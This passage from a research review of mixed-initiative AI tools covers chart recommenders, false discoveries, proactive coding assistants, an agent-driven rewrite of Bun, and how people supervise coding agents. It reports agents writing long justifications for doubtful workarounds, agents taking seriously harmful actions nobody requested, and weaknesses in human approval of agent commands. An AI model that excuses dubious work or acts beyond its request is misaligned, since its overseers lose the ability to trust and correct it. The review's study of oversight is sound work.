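"Interacting" with a chart could mean just resting the mouse on it for half a second, so the second row is a rough guide to what people looked at. Both programs still clearly widened the search, but they differed in how well they suited answering a specific question. For that, 15 of the 16 participants in the first study preferred the manual tool. In the second, five leaned towards the manual tool, four towards Voyager 2, and seven had no preference. Letting people specify part of a chart seems to have removed Voyager's main drawback without narrowing the search, although this compares two small studies with different participants.

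Seeing more charts did not lead people to save more of them. In both studies, they bookmarked charts at about the same rate with either tool and were about equally confident that they had covered the data. Their confidence was a poor guide to coverage, since they overlooked about 20% of the variables with the manual tool and only 7% with Voyager 2. The recommendations did influence what people saved, and 69% of the charts they bookmarked in Voyager included a variable that the program had added. One person said Voyager 2's related charts were so good that "I start thinking less", and wondered whether that was a good thing.

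Both studies measured coverage, bookmarks and ratings, but neither checked whether the patterns people bookmarked were real. The results therefore support the claim that recommendations broaden exploration, but don't show whether they make people's conclusions more reliable.

### Thirty-six systems and no agreed definition

Much of the research on tools like these has the same gap. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* examined 36 systems from the past two decades that their developers call mixed-initiative. In 20 of them (18 by another count in the same review), the machine offers a few options and the person picks one. The systems cover five levels of automation, and at the highest, the machine acts and then informs the person.

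None of the 36 systems explicitly set the goal, but they could still shift it through their recommendations. An analyst who asks about wards and receives a striking chart about age may well start asking about age. If mixed initiative means that the lead can pass between person and machine, many of these systems barely qualify, because the machine proposes and the person does nearly everything else. The review found no system that combined fully autonomous work with efficient handovers.

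Researchers don't agree on what "mixed-initiative" means. Some apply the term to systems that follow Horvitz's twelve principles, while others require that neither the person nor the machine dominate the analysis. Classifying the systems also took a lot of judgement. The reviewers worked in pairs, and before discussing their differences, the two members of a pair shared 45% to 74% of their labels, depending on the attribute. They agreed least about which of Horvitz's principles a system followed. They placed Voyager at the highest level they observed because it designs complete charts by itself. But its gallery also offers a person options to choose from, which would place it with most of the other systems.

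There are many of these systems but less evidence that they help. Of the 36 papers, 17 relied on interviews with potential users, and only 8 compared the system with a person or an AI working alone. Voyager and Voyager 2 are among the 8, and both were compared with a person using a manual tool. None of the 36 papers gave speed over automation alone as a reason to share the work. That omission was understandable when software could not do the whole job, but it is serious now because Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results show that people with AI tend to do better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

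This literature therefore suggests that some recommendation tools have helped people work faster or explore more widely than they did by hand, but it does not settle whether shared initiative improves data analysis. The review also included only papers with "mixed-initiative" in the title or abstract, so its finding about goals may not hold for similar tools under other names.

### Twenty charts of noise

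Looking more widely has a statistical price. Imagine 20 independent charts of data that contain no real patterns, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference that looks real. The chance that the first chart misleads nobody is 0.95, and the chance that none of the 20 does is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false pattern is therefore

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

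If each chart independently has a 5% chance of showing a pattern that is only a fluke, the chance of at least one fluke grows with the number of charts. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. In the first Voyager study, people using the manual tool saw 31 charts on average, which would give a chance of about 80%. Voyager showed 100, which would raise it to more than 99%. The actual risk was different because the charts shared variables and many of the patterns were surely genuine. A wider search finds more real patterns as well as more flukes, and the researchers didn't measure the proportion of each.

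In a second calculation, Binnig and colleagues consider 100 possible relationships, ten of them real, and a test that detects a real one 80% of the time. On average, the test finds eight of the ten. It also flags 5% of the other 90, which adds 4.5 false discoveries. More than a third of its discoveries are therefore false, even though each passed a test at the usual 5% level.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people are misled by such patterns. Participants explored artificial datasets, so the researchers knew which patterns were real. More than 60% of the insights participants reported were false.

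This figure probably overstates the danger in ordinary work. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the participants had no incentive to be cautious and that the charts didn't show how uncertain the results were. It contrasts the experiment with one by Battle and Heer, in which people used Tableau to answer specific questions and got at most 25% of them wrong. The first percentage is the share of volunteered findings that were false, while the second is the share of set questions answered wrongly. But chart recommenders are meant for open-ended exploration, which is closer to the first experiment.

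Expert steering may not help much here. In *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, Zgraggen (2018) designed tools to let subject-matter experts who aren't statisticians or programmers explore data, but also warned that visual analysis tools might inflate the rate of false discoveries. Knowing the subject could even make matters worse. If a chart shows more readmissions after Tuesday discharges, an experienced ward manager can probably think of a reason, even if the pattern is due to chance. One of the biologists in Hugie and colleagues' study similarly explained away the agent's oversized cells.

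### Two million charts from 104 people

If an AI draws 20 charts and shows an analyst the best three, the analyst can't take the other 17 into account, whereas an analyst who drew all 20 by hand may remember doing so.

Binnig and colleagues tested their own version of SeeDB, a program that recommends charts. SeeDB starts from a chart the user has made, tries different filters on the data, and recommends the versions that differ most from the original. It treats a large difference as interesting, even though small groups often differ a lot by chance. Given 104 people's answers to 86 mostly unrelated survey questions, it generated 2,078,608 possible charts and recommended 708,109 of them, about a third.

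One recommendation concerned an apparent link between people's favourite potato chips and where they would like to work. Among people who don't believe in aliens, the link reversed. The result was not statistically significant. If there were no real connection, a result at least that strong would appear 59% of the time (a p-value of 0.59).

A simple test dismisses the link involving aliens, but it misses other spurious links. The survey also suggested that people who have been in a sauna are more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in *The Simpsons*. This link had a p-value of 0.036, so it passed at the usual 5% level. But if all two million charts had shown only noise, about 75,000 of them would have had a p-value at least that low. A user who carefully tests the one chart on the screen would still be misled, because the test doesn't account for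 the search that produced the chart.

The number of recommendations depends on a cut-off that Binnig and colleagues took from an example in the original SeeDB paper. A real user would see only the highest-ranked charts, but this is not very reassuring, because those are the charts the search selected most strongly for being unusual.

Binnig and colleagues also list Voyager among the recommenders that ignore the risk of false discoveries. But its successor, Voyager 2, sorts its suggestions mainly by the type and name of the variables instead of searching for striking patterns, and users decide what looks interesting. Its developers suggested that large tables might need sorting by statistical measures, such as the strength of an association. That would save users time, but it would also move much of the search into the software, and users couldn't see how many charts it had passed over.

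AI agents can choose the statistical method as well as the chart, as agents with opposing personas did in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. A single chart from such an agent can be accurate in every detail and still mislead readers about the data as a whole.

### Keeping count

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence for each chart. With 20 charts, it divides the 5% significance level by 20, to 0.25% for each, which brings the chance of any false pattern back to about 5%. But with two million charts, the level would be about 0.0000024%, and hardly any real pattern among 104 people could meet it.

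The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of discoveries that are false instead of trying to prevent every false one. With 20 charts, it sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. It then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. The procedure needs all the results at once, but someone exploring data wants to know about each chart as it appears. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) proposed ways to build such controls into the tools.

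The software also has to identify what people are comparing. Counting charts isn't enough, because a chart with 20 bars contains 190 pairs that someone might compare. QUDE, a system planned by Binnig and colleagues, would guess a hypothesis for each chart and let the user correct it.

Another approach is to treat the AI's charts as hypotheses and test them on records it didn't use. This works well if there is plenty of data. With a small group, such as a company's 100 best customers, splitting the records makes it much easier to miss a real pattern. Zgraggen and colleagues found that an analysis without fresh data can do about as well if it accounts for every comparison a person made, including those that found nothing.

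People don't normally keep such a list, since a glance at a chart leaves no record. An AI can log every chart it draws at almost no cost, so this is one respect in which handing over the search could make an analysis more reliable. Suppose the hospital AI investigates why readmissions have risen by checking ten patient characteristics in each of 12 wards. If nothing unusual is going on, about six of the 120 comparisons will still look significant. An analyst who sees only the three most striking will probably believe them. With a note that they came from 120 comparisons, the analyst has a good reason to wait for the next quarter's data. (The log wouldn't include charts that colleagues had drawn from the same data.)

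A chart's form can help too. Sarma and colleagues had people recruited online play a manager deciding which regions were profitable on average. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each showing the profits of 20 of a region's 200 stores, and their pay depended on their decisions. Some saw only the individual stores, while others saw a range or a curve showing how uncertain the average was.

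People who saw the uncertainty did better than a statistical test that ignores the number of comparisons, but worse than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Those who saw only the stores did worse than both methods. An AI that leaves out the uncertainty to keep a chart simple therefore removes information that helps people resist false patterns.

### Checking with a second chart

People who check an AI's work often draw their own chart. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people an article about the film industry, the data behind it, and a browser extension with four tools: an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a table and a chart builder. The participants used the chart builder for 105 of the 156 claims they investigated, more than any other tool. In 55 cases they opened it after the automatic check had finished. Building a chart let them choose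 the variables, rows, summary and form themselves rather than leaving those choices to the AI.

The automatic check ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models now outperform. It often produced broken or wrongly scaled charts, and participants sometimes trusted its written conclusion while ignoring the faulty chart beside it. The researchers had planted six claims with known answers in the article. The table compares the verdicts on those claims with the researchers' own.

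| Type of claim | Verdicts | Automatic check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

The participants did only slightly better than the AI, and they judged about half of the misleading claims correctly. Yet their confidence averaged 6.3 out of 7 when they called a claim misleading and 6.6 when they called one true. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether drawing charts improved their verdicts. Drawing charts also took skill. One participant found it "too much of a mental task", and people who avoided it had to rely on AI tools they trusted less.

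Most of the mistakes on misleading claims involved the same claim. The article correctly stated that dramas had the highest average rating, then concluded that audiences universally prefer serious stories. A chart of ratings by genre would confirm the statement about ratings and could easily make the conclusion seem confirmed too. The data also included each film's worldwide earnings, so a reader could have drawn another chart to see whether audiences spent more on dramas.

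## Assistants that write code

An AI that writes code might safely take more of the initiative than one that draws charts, because code allows a more mechanical check. A computer can run the code on a case with a known answer, while someone who doubts a chart can draw another and compare the two by eye. The AI that writes code still has to choose when to interrupt, and its users still have to decide how much of its work to read.

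### Offers after a commit

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added an assistant to Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used the assistant in their own work for five days, and it made 229 unrequested offers to help improve their code.

The offers came at three kinds of moment. Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit, which records a finished set of changes in the project's history. They opened 46% of the 35 that followed an unclear request to the editor's AI. They opened 31% of the 39 that came just after they had turned down an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62%.

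Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing. Someone who has just committed code has finished a piece of work and is ready to review it, while someone in the middle of a task has to stop to read the offer. This is plausible, and it fits Horvitz's advice to consider where the user's attention is. But a developer who has just refused an AI's edit has also suggested that they don't want its help, as people did when they refused Clippy's, so the comparison can't show whether the offer came at a bad time or was unwanted at any time.

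The 52% engagement rate doesn't show that the suggestions were correct either, because developers counted as engaged once they opened an offer in a chat panel, before seeing the suggestion. The hospital analyst would have counted as engaged by opening an offer to tidy the script, even if the suggestion was to remove a check for blank dates. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable, and one complained that the assistant had summarised a commit and presented the summary as advice. To protect privacy, Kuo and colleagues collected no code, so they couldn't measure whether the assistant improved it.

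Developers took 45.4 seconds on average to respond to a proactive suggestion and 101.4 seconds to respond to one they had requested. Part of the gap is probably because 42% of the requested suggestions were example snippets that the developer had to adapt, compared with 15% of the proactive ones. The rest were patches that the editor could apply directly. Timing stopped only when the developer pressed "Accept" or "Copy", so a short time could mean that a suggestion was easy to understand or that the developer hardly checked it. The statistical test assumes matched pairs, but the researchers ran it on randomly sampled sessions.

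### Faster to read, no faster to finish

An earlier experiment, reported in Pu, Lazaro and colleagues' *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), compared proactive and reactive help on similar tasks. Eighteen programmers each wrote three small Python programs, using a different version of a GPT-4 assistant for each. The reactive version mostly waited for a request. The second version started conversations and edited the code on its own initiative. The third, Codellaborator, did the same but also used its own cursor to show where it was working, and let people discuss particular lines beside the code.

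| Average | Reactive | Proactive | Proactive and visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret one AI response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Sense of disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that proactive help made programmers more efficient. Participants interpreted each response faster, and several said they felt more productive. But programmers took about 17 minutes per program on average, with no significant difference between the versions. The visible cursor seems to have made the interruptions easier to bear, although the difference in disruption between the two proactive versions wasn't significant.

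The assistant's timing rules had mixed success. People engaged with two-thirds of the interventions that came after they ran their program, when there was a result to discuss. They ignored about half of those that followed a finished block of code, many of which only acknowledged the work and offered more help. Intervening after a pause in typing worked badly because people who had stopped typing were often thinking hard, and keyboard activity alone doesn't show whether someone is stuck or about to solve the problem.

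Most participants said they disliked interruptions while writing new code, but interactions at that stage were no more likely than average to disrupt. The stage accounted for 18 of the 55 disruptions, the largest group, but also for 38% of all interactions. Debugging accounted for 26% of interactions and only four disruptions, perhaps because a programmer whose test has just failed usually wants to know why.

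Handing over small tasks also caused trouble. When the assistant asked one participant who should write an import statement, the participant offered to do it. The assistant approved but then wrote the statement itself.

Half the participants settled into watching and reviewing while the AI wrote. Several said that they understood the code less well as a result, or felt that it wasn't theirs, and worried about maintaining it later. Pu and colleagues didn't test this, for instance by asking people to change the finished program a week later. Still, participants passed all the supplied tests in 50 of 54 tasks, so passing tests and worrying about not understanding the code can clearly go together. (Lost practice can also weaken people's ability to take over, as "When handing over control improves reliability" describes.)

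### A threshold measured in seconds

Before agents could write whole programs, code assistants mostly proposed the next few lines in grey text. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for deciding when such a suggestion is worth showing. The rule applies the action threshold of Horvitz, one of the coauthors, to a programmer's time.

Let *v* be the time it takes to check a suggestion, *l* the time spent waiting for it, *w* the time it takes to write the code by hand after rejecting it, and *e* the time it takes to edit it after accepting it. The assistant should hide the suggestion if the probability that the programmer will accept it is below

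*p*\* = (*v* + *l*) / (*w* − *e*).

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 10 seconds to check and 20 to fix, while writing the code by hand takes 60. The threshold is 10 / (60 − 20), or 0.25. Horvitz's formula divides the harm by the sum of harm and benefit. A rejected suggestion wastes 10 seconds and an accepted one saves 60 − 20 − 10 = 30, so the formula also gives 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25.

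This version improves on LookOut's by counting the time a person spends checking. But Mozannar and colleagues could barely predict that time, so in practice they estimated only the probability of acceptance. They tested their method on records from 535 Microsoft programmers who had used GitHub Copilot in 2022. At one setting, it would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. At a stricter setting, it would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

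The stricter setting seems almost as accurate, but it would have removed about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted, compared with about 6% at the milder one. The acceptance rate among the remaining suggestions would have risen from 22.5% to about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues calculated 45.6%, but expected that figure to be too high. They didn't test whether the method helped programmers finish sooner. GitHub later built a minimal version of it into Copilot.

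In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking about their code. Using these labels raised the accuracy of the predictions from 62% to 84%. This supports Pu and colleagues' finding that an assistant can infer little from a pause without information about what the person is doing.

Choosing *which* suggestion to show by its chance of acceptance had the perverse effect of favoring short ones. The researchers gave their model correct solutions to 164 programming problems and let it choose how much of each to show. Once the programmer had written a line or more, the model chose to show a fifth of the solution or less for over 60 problems, and for at least 40 it chose a single word or symbol. Short suggestions are easy to accept because they contain little that could be wrong. An AI trained this way to propose analyses might offer steps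 too small to provoke an objection, such as "remove rows with blank dates".

The formula also assumes that checking a suggestion catches its mistakes. Suppose one accepted suggestion in 20 contains a mistake that the programmer doesn't notice and later spends ten minutes repairing. That adds an average of 30 seconds to the time each accepted suggestion takes. The gap between *w* and *e* shrinks from 40 seconds to 10, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 1, so the suggestion is worth showing only if the programmer is certain to accept it. If code written by hand contains just as many hidden mistakes, the threshold returns to 0.25. A team would therefore need to know how many errors survive in both kinds of code, which acceptance rates don't measure.

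All this concerns an assistant that offers a few lines at a time. When an agent writes code for an hour, a person can't check each line as it appears, so much more depends on automatic checks.

### What a test can find

A compiler translates code into a form that a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Types, which state what kind of value a variable can hold, let the compiler reject more. If the hospital's programmer declares that a discharge date may be missing, the compilers for some languages will reject code that ignores the possibility. The AI then has to write code to handle the blank dates. But that code will compile whether it drops a stay with no discharge date or counts it as a transfer.

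A test runs the code on an example and compares the result with an expected answer. Given ten stays with discharge dates and one readmission, the hospital AI's code returns 10% and passes. A test can expose the mistake only if it includes a stay with no discharge date and someone who knows about the transfers supplies the expected answer. If the AI also writes the test, the test may well rest on the same false assumption, and the code will pass.

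Once a test is written, it can be rerun after every code change with little effort. But it finds only violations of what someone specified. This limit matters less for a sorting program, where almost everyone agrees on the right order, than for a readmission rate, where there is less agreement on the definition.

AI reviewers seem to have a similar limit. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. When the bugs depended on domain knowledge and the models had no specification to read, four models from three families found anywhere from none to all, depending on the bug and the model. Five functions per experiment are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the pattern matches the hospital case, where a second AI that lacks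 information about transfers has little reason to object to dropping blanks.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the Zig language. It suffered from crashes and memory leaks that the compiler of another language, Rust, can often prevent. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it. The translation used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

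| Power | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Set the goal | Sumner wanted the same program in Rust, with fewer memory bugs |
| Propose | Sumner and Claude discussed a translation guide for about three hours, and Claude wrote it down |
| Decide | Sumner chose to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, and agents made the detailed choices |
| Execute | Up to 64 Claude agents at a time |
| Check | The compiler, Bun's existing tests, AI reviewers and Sumner |
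| Stop | Sumner could change or halt the work, and decided when to merge it into the main project |

Sumner set the goal and made the main decisions, the agents handled nearly all the steps, and software did most of the checking. The finished change added about a million lines. At one line per second, reading them all would have taken 35 eight-hour days, more than three times as long as the whole project. Sumner read a good deal of the code alongside the original, but mainly checked that the reviewing agents were finding real discrepancies.

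Sumner also started small, having the agents translate three files before the other 1,445. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of the code. Early on, agents working in the same folder undid each other's changes, so Sumner had them stop using the commands responsible. Later, the agents wrote long comments to excuse doubtful workarounds. Under a new rule, reviewers had to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. Air traffic controllers divided the work with STAR in much the same way, choosing a strategy and leaving the program to carry it out.

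At least two reviewing agents examined each change, with instructions to look for mistakes. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, so the author's explanations couldn't influence them. This is hard to arrange with a human expert who has followed the work. The reviewers caught several serious memory errors that the compiler hadn't flagged. But they were also Claude, so they might share some of the author's blind spots.

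The project could rely on automatic checks because it began with an unusually complete specification. Bun's tests made more than a million checks, and they were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version too. The agents could consult the old program for anything the tests didn't cover. Before merging the new version, Sumner confirmed that every test passed on six platforms and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

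The new version still had 19 known faults that the old version didn't have. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an "assert" in the Zig code, a line that checks an assumption, also added a file to a list. The agents translated it into a Rust assert that exists only in test builds, so the version for users never added the file. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached the new limit.

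Nineteen faults are few for a project of this size, and Sumner has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, while the agents used about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's listed prices. The tests and the published code make Sumner's main claims unusually easy to check, although this is a developer's account of their own project, using their employer's model, and not a controlled comparison.

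A hospital analysis rarely comes with an old program that already gives the right answers. Instead, someone who knows the wards could work out one month's readmission rate by hand, and the hospital could require any new code to reproduce it. Code that dropped transfers would probably fail this test if the month included any, but otherwise it would pass, and the analyst might trust it more than before. The person choosing the month therefore needs to look for one with records that code is likely to mishandle.

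### Approving 97% of requests

Besides writing code, coding agents run commands that can delete files or change live systems. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before each command or file change, unless the user had chosen otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

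Like the hospital analyst's 40 approvals out of 40, this figure doesn't show whether people read what they approve. Anthropic studied that with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through, the research company running the test replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic check by an AI model would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

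Combining the testers' decisions with the automatic check would hardly have helped. The testers caught only six commands that the check let through, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone, and it would have required a person to answer every request.

Testers seem to have become worse at refusing dangerous commands with repetition. They refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits Bainbridge's warning about vigilance. Having to click each time seems to have done no more to keep testers alert than writing down readings does for operators.

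The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers with a live database may be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default for many customers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent evidence about its resistance to attacks.

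Anthropic's data from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Routine approval can weaken oversight while seeming to strengthen it. It produces a record in which a person authorised every step, but it uses up the attention they need for the few steps that matter. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, each takes five seconds to answer, and people catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They would then spend about ten hours answering requests to catch one dangerous one. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that bypasses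 permission requests.

People are much more willing to object to a plan. When Claude Code presents one for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may only want a different approach, and plans probably contain more to disagree with than single commands, so this isn't a measure of how well people catch errors. But a plan states the main choices in words before the work begins, when changing them takes little effort. For the hospital analyst, a plan with the line "exclude stays with no discharge date" would be far more useful than 40 requests to run a script. ("Agents that carry out a whole investigation" looks at joint planning of research.)

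### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People can also supervise an agent by letting it run and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that users move towards this as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupt rises from 5% to 9%.

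Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are monitoring actively. That may be so, but the figures are averages and don't show that the people who stopped approving steps are the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption shows that someone noticed something, but not how much they missed. Nobody has published an equivalent of the planted-command test for people who watch an agent run.

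The agent can also hand control back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The table shows some common reasons for these clarification requests and interruptions, as classified by Claude.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
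| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People most often interrupt because they have information the agent lacks, which is similar to the hospital's problem. Relying on the agent to ask therefore has limits, since in these cases it had carried on without the information. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

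Based on these data, Anthropic advises against rules requiring people to approve every action, and says people should instead be able to step in when it matters. The experiment with the planted commands supports the advice against such rules, but whether people can step in when it matters depends heavily on the kind of work. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release, and that supervision may develop differently where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. For example, the hospital analyst can't learn from watching a script run that a blank date means a transfer.

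### Who reviews the code

Software teams usually have a second check on new code, because programmers submit changes as pull requests that colleagues can read before the code is merged. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares how pull requests by AI agents and by people are reviewed in the same projects.

| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
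|---|---|---|
| AI only | 58% | 53% |
| People and AI | 34% | 22% |
| People only | 8% | 25% |

Among pull requests with a recorded review, people took part in 42% of the reviews of agents' work and 47% of the reviews of people's work, a modest difference. Their comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's. Reviewers of agents' work may be steering the author more and judging the code less, although some may read a change carefully without commenting.

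Reviewing an agent's code seems to take more effort than reviewing a person's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. More rounds could mean that the reviewers found more faults, or that the agents needed several attempts to fix the same one. The average may combine two very different groups, since *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests tend either to merge immediately or to go through repeated rounds and fail. The amount of review also differs between products. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents, Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each.

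None of these figures shows how many errors the reviewers caught. To measure that, researchers would have to plant errors in AI-written code, ideally including some that take domain knowledge to spot, and count how many professional reviewers find. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related complaint that existing studies offer little insight into how individual reviewers judge an AI's changes.

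*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that teams should stop requiring people to inspect code. It claims that agents can now do the job, and that compulsory human review delays work while giving only an appearance of assurance. The paper contains no new experiment. The Bun port supports its argument, since no person could have inspected all of that change in the time available, and Anthropic's testers show that a required check can become a formality. But approving a command between other tasks is different from sitting down to review a colleague's code, so the testers' 13.6% is weak evidence of how well reviewers do.

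The paper itself lists four purposes of code review: to find defects, enforce conventions, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of how the program is changing. A team that stops reading its code needs another way to do these things, especially if its members already feel that they don't understand what the AI has written, as some of Pu and colleagues' participants did.

Agents also need a specification to check the code against, and people may be more useful reviewing the specification than the code. The hospital AI could include a page of examples with its script, each giving a few patient records and the rate they should produce. A ward clerk who has never programmed could read the page in five minutes and notice that a patient who went to another facility was missing from the count.

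## Agents that carry out a whole investigation

While agents translated Bun, Sumner could test the new program against the old one at any time. An open-ended investigation has no equivalent to test against. Suppose the hospital asks an agent why readmissions have risen. Over two days, the agent chooses what to compare, cleans the data, runs dozens of analyses, abandons some lines of inquiry and writes a report. By the time anyone reads the report, the agent has made most of the decisions that shaped it.

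### Where a person can step in

The analyst can steer the agent by changing its goal, its plan, a single step or only the final report.

| What the analyst changes | Example | When the change comes |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Ask only about heart patients | Before the agent starts |
| The plan | Add a step to ask the wards what a blank discharge date means | Before any analysis |
| A step | Put back the 100 undated stays | Before later steps use the data |
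| The report | Add a warning that the figures leave out transfers | After two days' work |

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and turned them into five papers. During development, the kind of research the agent produced changed with the one or two sentences that set the research area. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, so a person may add most by choosing the question.

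An early mistake spreads to everything that depends on it. If an agent takes 20 steps and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%. For 100 steps, it is 13%. Agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the real odds may be better.

How often a person should look in depends on how long a check takes and how much work a mistake would waste. As an illustration, suppose the agent makes *λ* mistakes an hour, and the analyst checks every *h* hours, spends *c* hours on each check and catches everything. A mistake will on average have spoiled *h*/2 hours of work by the next check. If an hour of the agent's time matters *w* times as much as an hour of the analyst's, the total loss per hour is

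*c*/*h* + *λwh*/2,

which is smallest when *h* = √(2*c*/*λw*). With six-minute checks, one mistake every 20 hours and *w* = 1, the analyst should look in every two hours. If the agent's time matters only a tenth as much, every six hours or so is enough. But the formula treats mistakes as equally likely at any time, whereas decisions about which records to include tend to come early. It therefore makes sense to check more often at the start.

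### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only watch the agent and stop it in an emergency.

As a collaborator, the hospital analyst would see "clean the data" in the agent's plan and could take over deciding which stays to count. The decision might take ten minutes, and every later analysis would include the transfers.

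An analyst who only observes would have a log of perhaps 2,000 lines, one of which records that the agent removed 100 rows. Even if the analyst spotted that line, they could only stop the run, which would also interrupt the sound work. Many would probably let it continue and hope the missing rows didn't matter.

The analyst can change roles during an investigation, collaborating for the first hour and observing after that. This would take little of the analyst's time and let them take part in the choices that most of the later work depends on.

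### A plan that both sides can edit

Kazemitabaar and colleagues let analysts edit an AI's assumptions one step at a time. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a document editor with a built-in agent, also lets researchers decide who does each step. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it from the scientific literature. The researcher picks a plan and can then edit, add or delete steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves.

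The agent can run the plan until it reaches a step assigned to the researcher, or pause after every step. The researcher can also correct a step's output, such as by removing irrelevant papers from a list, before the agent uses it. If an edit makes the rest of the plan obsolete, Cocoa proposes new steps to replace it.

Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, all in or near computer science, tried Cocoa on an open question from their own work. They worked on another of their questions with an ordinary chat interface to the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o. The table shows their median ratings out of 5.

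| Rating | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer towards something helpful | 3 | 4 (significant) |
| Easy to use | 4.5 | 4 (not significant) |
| Useful and insightful results | 3.5 | 3.5 (not significant) |

Nobody found Cocoa harder to steer than the chat. With Cocoa, people spent more of the session correcting the agent's output (15%, compared with 3% for the chat) and less of it just looking at output (34%, compared with 54%). Several paused after each step so that they wouldn't waste later steps on a bad list of papers.

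But the extra steering didn't make people rate the results as more useful, and no independent expert judged what they produced. The experiment also can't show which part of Cocoa helped, since the chat had neither an editable plan nor editable steps.

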